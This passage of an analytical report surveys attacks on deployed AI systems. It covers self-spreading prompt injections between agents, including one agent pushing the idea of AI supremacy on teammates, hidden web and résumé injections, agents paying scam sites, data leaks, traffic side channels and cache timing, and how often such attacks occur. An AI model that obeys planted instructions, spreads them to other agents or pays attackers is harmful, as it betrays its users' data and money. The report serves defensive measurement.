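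Individual assistants differed widely from these averages. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single widely read file led to 22 of the 30 infections. Screening the most widely shared files could therefore prevent much of the spread. Clearing an assistant's memory isn't enough, because the next infected file can reinfect it, so clean-up in the formula for R must include the files.

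The simulations favoured the attacker in two ways. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. The assistants could also send files to any public server. OpenClaw allows this by default, but a cautious company could block it.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and pass on through ordinary messages. In a team of six coding agents, one infected agent tried to convert the others to causes ranging from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. When the infected agent could contact only one teammate, the idea usually failed to reach the rest.

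The team also tested long chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. The idea often changed as each agent retold it in its own words, but prompts that required an exact copy survived better. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, adds that four prompts requiring specific actions, such as deleting files, all survived 20 transfers.

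Adding a one-paragraph warning about such ideas to the system prompt almost completely stopped the spread. According to Xakep, the researchers tried more than 150 variants against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. However, 150 variants is a small search compared with the 4,002 test runs that *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed to find an attack that spread reliably between assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna.

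### Has a self-spreading prompt escaped?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly documented a prompt spreading from agent to agent in real use, but several of the necessary pieces exist outside research simulations.

Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy found a way to make Microsoft Copilot copy hidden instructions from one Word document into another. Anyone who then uses the new document as a source can spread the instructions further. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published the findings after 144 days, with no fix in place, and withheld the text of the attack.

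AI systems can also invent self-replicating prompt injections. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its attacking model, GPT-Red, had found some. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but only in simulations.

People have also planted text for agents to find. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours. *MalSkillBench* describes two published skills with a script that rewrites the agent's prompt to make spreading part of the agent's purpose. Neither finding shows that one agent infected another.

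A self-spreading attack might face few defenses in public deployments. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated such an attack on a widely used agent framework in a closed test network, then examined the settings of public deployments. The controls that would have stopped the attack were off in every deployment observed.

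## Leaks from the service around the model

A deployed AI system also relies on ordinary software and services, including a database, login pages, network connections and suppliers. An attacker can steal data from any of these without tricking the model. The data are unusually revealing because people describe tax problems, illnesses and quarrels at work to chatbots in detail. An assistant's logs may also contain every document it retrieved to answer users.

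A question that an employee typed this morning may already be in a log, a cache and a series of network packets. It isn't in the model's weights, which is where memorised training data leaks from. The provider can delete a log much more easily than it can remove one document's influence from a trained model.

### Stored conversations

Providers store conversations so that users can return to them and staff can investigate faults and abuse. A leak often starts with a wrong setting. Database software can require a password and block outside connections, but an engineer in a hurry may leave both protections off.

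In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that would run commands from anyone on the internet. Wiz's researchers found it by checking which of DeepSeek's internet addresses accepted connections from strangers. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own services. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but someone else could have copied the chats first.

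Users can also publish conversations without realising it. ChatGPT lets people create a web link to a chat, and in mid-2025 it offered a tick box that allowed search engines to list the page. In July, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats through Google, some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days and asked search engines to drop the pages. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button had created public pages without a clear warning.

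A provider can avoid many of these leaks by not keeping conversations, but it then has less evidence of misuse, such as the copying campaigns that providers detect by comparing many requests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers businesses a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

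### Open model servers and tool connectors

Organisations that run an open model themselves also have to secure the server. Many use Ollama, a free program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it has no built-in login. An owner who changes that default so that colleagues can use the model may accidentally give access to anyone on the internet.

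A stranger who finds such a server can use its computing power at the owner's expense or delete its models. If the server is part of a larger application with access to files or tools, the stranger may be able to reach those too.

Researchers count open servers with search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which regularly contact internet addresses and record the responses. In September 2025, Cisco's security researchers reported more than 1,100 open Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had a model ready to respond. In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 such servers in 130 countries.

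The two counts don't show a 150-fold increase in four months, because Cisco ran a limited search, while the later study added up every address observed over 293 days. Home internet connections often change address, so the later total may include some computers more than once. A small minority of the servers accounted for most of the sightings. Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could call tools, but their owners may not have connected any.

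Tool connectors can be open in the same way, even when the software isn't malicious. In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers on the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and every one listed its tools without requiring a login. They didn't try to run the tools, so the study doesn't show how many servers would have allowed that without a login too.

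### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

A company can secure its own servers and still lose data through a supplier. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used its own AI agents to enter Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software made by other companies. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and did not need to mislead Claude to get in.

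According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post's reporting, Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts for some customers and partners, as well as basic user account records. It says the intruders did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' replies, its AI systems' code or the model weights.

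The 12 hours don't include earlier failed attempts. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' tools.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs.

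The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral presents it as a warning that weaknesses in everyday business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

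Cathedral and Anthropic both have a financial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the US government, and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request. He judged the findings significant and said that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but that the problem is hard for every company.

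### What encrypted traffic reveals

A side channel is an unintended clue, such as the size or timing of a message, that reveals something about its content. Chatbots normally encrypt their traffic, so an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can't read it. But encryption adds only a constant amount, C, to the size of each piece of data:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

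Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. If each packet carries one token plus 100 bytes of overhead, the answer "Yes, it is illegal." might produce packets of 103, 101, 103, 103, 108 and 101 bytes. An eavesdropper can find the length of every token by subtracting 100 from each packet's size.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used these lengths to reconstruct the likely wording of answers. Several providers began adding random filler to packets or sending tokens in groups. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), these changes made the attack ineffective.

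In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried the easier task of identifying a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes of packets and the time between them, then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

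Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are really on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. The researchers summarised the results with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. These are some of the results:

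| Model | Tokens sent at a time | Area under the curve | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1 | 100.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1 | 98.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that an eavesdropper watches 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. The test was too small to measure precision at that ratio. The published percentages fit a test set of about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, so "100%" means no false alarms among those 2,343. A classifier with one false alarm per 5,000 unrelated conversations would probably have passed the same test without any. But at the 10,000-to-1 ratio, if it caught 20% of the conversations about money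 laundering, it would raise 10 false alarms for every correct flag.

McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projection conservatively. They also expect real attackers to improve on their results by collecting more data or watching one person over many conversations. The unrelated questions covered a wide range of subjects, so the test provides little evidence about whether a classifier could tell a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud, for example. The eavesdropper also has to choose the topic in advance and train a classifier for it.

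### What providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account for customers, explains that OpenAI and Microsoft now add meaningless text of random length to each piece of an answer, and that Mistral does something similar.

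In a before-and-after test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced one classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk impractical to exploit. A high score is compatible with that view because most flags can still be false alarms when the topic is rare. In an earlier run on the same model, with a best score of 93.4%, only 1.5% of flags were projected to be correct at 20% recall.

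Sending more tokens at a time also helped with most models, but it makes the answer appear in bursts. Adding fake packets keeps the answer flowing smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic.

Agents may reveal even more, because different tasks produce different patterns of calls to the model. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,838 runs by teams of agents on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. For single chatbot prompts, it identified the correct category out of six with 76.7% accuracy. These figures may not carry over to commercial services, because the researchers ran open models on their own equipment and the classifier only had to choose from a fixed list.

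### Shared caches

Another side channel comes from prompt caching, which providers use to save money. When two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can store its calculations for the shared opening and reuse them, so the second answer starts sooner. If different customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

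*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected prompt caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. Most providers have since separated their caches by customer, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that used these providers directly.

Fahey then sent the same tests through OpenRouter, a gateway that gives customers access to many providers through one account. OpenRouter used its own credentials with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one, and strangers again shared caches. Groq disclosed in its replies that it had used cached text, so the attacker didn't need to time them. At Fireworks, replies began after an average of 0.386 seconds when the text was in the cache and 0.428 seconds when it wasn't.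 At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the tests found another user's text. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own credentials for each provider.

The experiment made the attacker's job easy, since each guess already matched the first 3,891 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt. Fahey argues that an attacker could recover an unknown prompt one token at a time but does not demonstrate this. To read an accounting firm's questions, an outsider would first have to guess the system prompt that precedes them. For the same reason, widely used system prompts are easier targets than private questions.

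### Where each leak has to be fixed

As a provider gains users, the chance that an engineer leaves its database open may not change much, but each such mistake exposes more people. If the provider keeps every conversation, doubling the number of conversations doubles the loss from a full breach. Closing the database protects everyone at once. Sharing links cause more separate incidents as the number of users grows, because each user can misunderstand the share button, but the provider can redesign the button for everyone.

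The number of model servers that strangers can reach depends on how many servers organisations run themselves and what share of those they leave open. The software's developer can make the default settings safer, but each owner still has to install the update and leave the protection on.

More users give eavesdroppers more conversations to watch. A provider can protect all its direct customers in one update by adding padding or separating its caches, as several did in 2025. An intermediary can undo that protection, as OpenRouter did with caches, and a firm that hosts its own model must add its own.

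A company's risk of a break-in through a supplier depends more on how many outside products it connects to its systems than on how many customers it has. If each of 30 products independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the company's annual risk would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers, but until it does, an attacker may be able to use that flaw to break into any of them.

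## How often deployed systems are attacked

Laboratory tests show whether an attack works but not how often anyone tries it. Measuring frequency requires counting both attacks and opportunities for attack, such as the web pages that assistants read or the tasks they carry out. Most published figures leave out the number of opportunities, and many count something other than attacks.

### Two scans of the public web

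Prompt injections on web pages are the easiest kind to count, because anyone can search for them. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of the Common Crawl web archive, whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. The search first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results.

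The real injections Google found were mostly pranks, attempts to make AI systems promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. One was meant to send AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

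Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did publish counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. After reviewing the 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages:

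9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

Those pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly a separate website). The owner of a large site can put the same injection on hundreds of pages by editing one template, so one person can make the page count jump. Google's 32% could include such jumps.

Site operators planted 80.6% of the injections on their own sites to influence visiting AI systems. Another 17.6% were in material that other organisations or people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and similar posts that outsiders added to someone else's site.

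To study the purposes of injections, the team added 3,312 more that it found through the search engines Censys and Shodan. Some injections had more than one purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
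| Promote a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive injections were requests for nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, but 157 contained commands that could do damage, such as by deleting files or database tables.

In both scans, pranks, self-promotion and resistance to AI crawlers were much more common than theft. But the scans searched the same archive for the same kinds of phrase, so they could have missed the same attacks. Scans also count old injections along with new ones. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

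Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages containing injections, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%), including six in which the model also warned about it. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a sentence was hidden from human readers.

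Some of the low rates are misleading. When the models received the full server response, they followed only 0.2% of injections. But 25.8% of these trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools, so the experiment didn't measure how often an agent would act on the planted text.

### What keyword searches miss

A search for known English phrases misses injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. It also misses pages behind a login and sites that show the planted text only to AI agents. Neither scan covered email, the route researchers used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

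A study of job applications suggests that a phrase search can miss many attacks. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. One of their two detectors compared the text visible on the page with the text a computer would extract from the file. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening, more than a thousand times the rate on the web.

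More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions. These listed skills or made-up experience in invisible type, so a search for instructions to an AI system would not have found them. They also don't count as prompt injection under any definition that requires instructions. If only passages with instructions are counted, the rate is at most about 0.1%, which could still be a hundred times the rate on the web.

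The difference makes sense because job applicants have something to gain and know that software may read their résumés. A deployment's exposure therefore depends heavily on what it reads, and the web average is a poor guide to the exposure of a recruitment assistant.

The number of attacks can rise even when their share falls. In the same study, the share of résumés with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number of such résumés kept growing because people submitted more résumés overall.

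### Payment fraud and criminal tools

Security companies sometimes find attacks that a web archive would miss, because they also monitor their customers' traffic. But they sell protection against these attacks, and they usually report striking cases without saying how much traffic they examined.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes web pages containing instructions for AI agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Scammers also hid text in an advertisement for "military glasses" to convince AI ad-review systems that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed review system.

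In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a fake documentation site for a programming library. Hidden text on the site told coding agents that they had to pay $3, by card or in cryptocurrency, for a licence to fix an error. Zscaler tried the site on an agent with simulated money and no spending limit, and the agent paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested.

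It isn't clear whether anyone lost money to the site through an agent. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so the site may still have had victims. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attacker chose a low price to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

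Zscaler linked the site to nine others that targeted AI agents. One of the nine was the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had already reported, so adding the two companies' cases would count it twice.

Criminals are also trying to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July, found subscriptions advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations may be especially useful to attackers because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts. The advertisements don't show that anyone has bought the tools or that they work, and Proofpoint doubts that agents would read the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It writes that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation.

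### Incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, and their entries can contain errors. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, states that the campaigns in the Zscaler case caused financial losses and classifies the harm as real rather than potential. Zscaler had shown only that four models paid with simulated money.

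Even when its entries are accurate, an incident database is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages before an incident appears in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be judged within scope. An accounting firm may never notice that its AI assistant forwarded a client's tax return to a stranger. Dramatic harm to a well-resourced, English-speaking victim is much more likely to be recorded.

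Databases also differ in what they count as one case:

- The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Counting reports instead of incidents would make the total four times as large.
- *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it has. Its authors warn that their counts depend on who publishes and can't be used to estimate how common incidents are.

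Media coverage also distorts comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a company may have few entries only because it gets less press attention.

Writers often cite growth in these databases as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) repeats the totals from Stanford University's annual AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals cover every kind of AI harm, so they don't show how much attacks on AI systems grew. The paper also cites an 89% annual increase, reported by the security company CrowdStrike, in attacks by people who use AI, whether or not the target is an AI system.

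Dividing incidents by use would be more informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insurance, tries this and reports that incidents fell relative to use. But its index combines news-based incidents with company disclosures, US reports of child exploitation and notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it mostly doesn't measure attacks on AI systems. Its authors also suspect that news outlets increasingly ignore routine AI incidents, which could make the ratio fall even if the true rate did not change.

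### Registered flaws, bug bounties and breach surveys

Security researchers record software flaws in public databases such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), including flaws that criminals may never have used. The number of entries grows when more researchers look for flaws or developers release more software.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) analyses 7,714 "incidents", of which 6,639 have usable labels. Of these, 6,297 (95%) come from three databases of software flaws. Readers could easily mistake these flaws for attacks because they are called incidents. The collection doesn't contain thousands of known attacks, but it is useful for studying which weaknesses programmers create.

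Bug-bounty totals can also rise without an increase in attacks, because companies pay for the reports. A company may receive more of them after it adds its AI products to the programme or raises the rewards. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems began as bug-bounty work, so a real intrusion counted in these totals may not involve a criminal.

Breach surveys can give the share of responding organisations that report a breach. But they count a firm with one AI assistant the same as a firm with a thousand, and a firm that never noticed a breach will answer no. The result also depends on whether the question covers only attacks through the model or includes stolen passwords and exposed databases.

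All these sources are harder to interpret when they give percentage increases without the original counts. A 340% increase, for example, could mean that cases rose from 5 to 22, but it could also result from a company starting to look for them.

### A survey of experts and a review of attacks

When counts are poor, researchers sometimes ask experts for estimates instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

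The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm of various sizes within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With practical precautions, they still gave five risks a chance above 10%, and all 24 a chance above 5%.

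The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The cyberattacks in this list are those carried out using AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated to real frequencies. The survey therefore can't show how often people attack deployed systems today.

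Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of AI services and sorted the attacks into 25 classes. For 22 of these classes, researchers in at least one study had tested the attack on a service that real customers use. The exceptions were membership inference, leaks from searchable document stores, and the theft or forgery of watermarks.

This is good evidence that the research applies to real products, but little evidence of how often criminals attack them. One test is enough for a class to count, even if the provider has since fixed the weakness. For example, recovering a model's last layer counts although OpenAI and Google have changed the features it relied on. The three exceptions may also work on real services, since the review's representative studies had not tried them there.

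A few of the studies looked for real misuse. One found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets, which either jailbroke commercial models or ran uncensored ones. Another scanned Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found 91 models with code that could attack the computer loading them. These numbers show that criminals supply such products, but they don't measure how many people use them or fall victim to them.

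### Why laboratory success is high and observed harm is low

Laboratory testers put their attacks directly in front of the model. On the open web, an assistant has to come across an injection first, and most of those it finds will be crude. For an assistant that opens random pages,

injections followed = pages opened × share of pages with an injection × chance that the model follows it

An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would see about three pages with injections in a year. If it followed 1.6% of the injections, as in Khodayari and colleagues' trials, it would follow one roughly every 20 years, and the injected instruction would probably be nonsensical.

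This estimate covers only chance encounters with injections like those in the scans. Attackers can also use search-engine tricks to make their pages more prominent, as in the Zscaler cases, or email a particular firm, and they can write better attacks than most found on the web. A firm that a skilled attacker has chosen can therefore face a high risk even though the average is low.

Several well-known flaws had little chance to cause harm because researchers reported them privately and the companies fixed them before publication. Proofpoint speculates that criminals may have little reason to develop new methods while ordinary fraud against people still works.

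Some successful attacks probably go unnoticed. The only trace of a hijacked assistant may be an ordinary-looking message in the sent folder, or a web request from the provider's servers that the victim's employer never sees. A company's report that it knows of no attacks is stronger evidence if its logs would have revealed one.

The attacks with the largest known totals leave obvious traces. Anthropic could count the exchanges in the copying campaigns because they passed through its own accounts, and investigators could count the malicious add-ons in the ClawHavoc campaign because the files were in a public marketplace. Comparable figures for prompt injection would be the number of agent tasks in which the model read planted instructions and the share in which it obeyed them. AI providers are best placed to measure this, but they would need to detect injections that their own filters missed.

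## Does wider deployment increase total exposure?

Existing counts of attacks are too patchy to show whether total losses rise as people deploy more AI systems. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Each deployment takes in untrusted content.
2. Attacks in that content sometimes succeed.
3. As deployments become more numerous and more powerful, they attract more attackers.
4. Defences don't improve fast enough to compensate.

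If all four are true, total expected loss rises even if each deployment becomes somewhat safer. The argument fits prompt injection best because that attack arrives in the content a system reads.

### The exposure formula

The total expected loss over a period, such as a day or a year, is

E = N × v × a × s × L

- N is the number of deployments.
- v is the number of items, such as emails or web pages, that each deployment reads in the period.
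- a is the share of those items that carry an attack.
- s is the share of those attacks that succeed.
- L is the average loss per success.

Comparing the total at two dates gives the condition for growth:

(N₂ ÷ N₁) × (v₂ ÷ v₁) × (a₂ ÷ a₁) × (s₂ ÷ s₁) × (L₂ ÷ L₁) > 1

If the number of deployments triples and each one reads twice as much, total exposure rises unless the risk per item read, a × s × L, falls to a sixth of its old level. If that risk only halves, total exposure triples.

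L has to be averaged over successful attacks, not over deployments. Suppose one firm's assistant suffers ten successful attacks a year and another firm's suffers one. If each attack costs the first firm $1,000 and the second firm $10, the total is $10,010. If the costs are swapped, the total is $1,100, although the two firms' costs per attack still average $505. Exposure is therefore highest when the assistants that read the most outside text also have the widest permissions. Assistants connected to a mailbox often read a lot of outside text and have wide permissions.

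E is also an average over possible outcomes, so it would be the same whether a thousand deployments failed on different days or all at once. That difference matters when systems share a weakness.

### A million agents reading web pages

Suppose a million agents each open 1,000 web pages a day. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million, so these agents would open about 8,000 affected pages a day:

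1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.000008 = 8,000

How many of the injections they followed would depend on the form in which the model received the page:

| What the model receives | Injections followed in tests | Followed per day by a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full server response | 0.2% | 16 |
| HTML, or a snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 88 |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 312 |
| Plain text, small models only | 8.0% | 640 |

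With the formats that keep a page's structure, the agents together would follow between 16 and about 90 planted instructions a day, though any one agent would follow one only once every 31 to 171 years.

Most of those instructions would be harmless. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were meant to steal data. If the agents followed injections in the same proportions, one of them would obey an instruction to steal data every two to eleven weeks, though the theft might still fail.

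The result depends heavily on which pages the agents open. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest rates on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Agents that mostly open well-known sites would encounter fewer than 8,000 injections a day. A few site owners can also change the average. One template, an instruction for AI systems to write a story, accounts for about an eighth of the affected pages in the study but appears on only two hosts.

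The number of pages is also a guess. If an agent opened 100 pages a day instead of 1,000, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

The quality of the attacks could matter more than any of this. If criminals replaced 1% of the 8,000 injections with well-made ones that worked half the time, the agents would follow 40 harmful instructions a day, with no increase in the number of injections on the web.

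Newer models resist far more attacks than older ones, but a small failure rate can still produce many failures when agents read a billion pages a day. The objection that models will soon resist almost every attack would hold if s fell faster than the number of attacks rose, or if firms limited what a fooled agent could do so that L was close to zero.

### Adoption and permissions

OpenAI's figures show how quickly N can grow. Its coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million users in March (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). By 21 July, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer product for office tasks, together had 10 million weekly users (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026). By the end of September they had more than 35 million (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

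The number of users rose 3.5-fold in ten weeks, so the risk per user would have had to fall by 71% to keep total exposure constant. That growth rate is unlikely to last, because ChatGPT Work was less than two weeks old at the July count.

User counts may understate the number of agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Longer tasks probably require agents to read more, which also raises v.

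Some agent counts may overstate total exposure. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management system, between May and mid-November. But a registered agent may do very little, or may read nothing written by an outsider.

The same problem affects the largest figure, the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter they wrote exposes it to no untrusted content. This is a good objection to the premise that every deployment takes in such content, and it makes 1.2 billion far too high a value for N in the formula. But total exposure still increases if deployments together read more text from outsiders, and new products are increasing that amount.

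In September, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which keep working between conversations. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) explains that a dot can watch a user's email and calendar and browse the web on its own cloud computer. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. It also plans to give each dot an email address, so anyone who learned the address could send the agent text.

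Dots can also do more than earlier assistants. With the user's permission, a dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords and pay for things. These permissions increase the maximum an attacker could gain from one successful attack, but the average loss depends on the safeguards.

Payments have fairly strong safeguards. The user has to confirm each payment, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says the agent never has access to the card details. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says a separate check also runs before a dot acts.

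Letting ChatGPT dots sign in to websites leaves more room for an attack. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that after the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. It also reports that OpenAI admits its safeguards make attacks through hidden web-page text less likely but can't rule them out.

### What makes an attack worth carrying out

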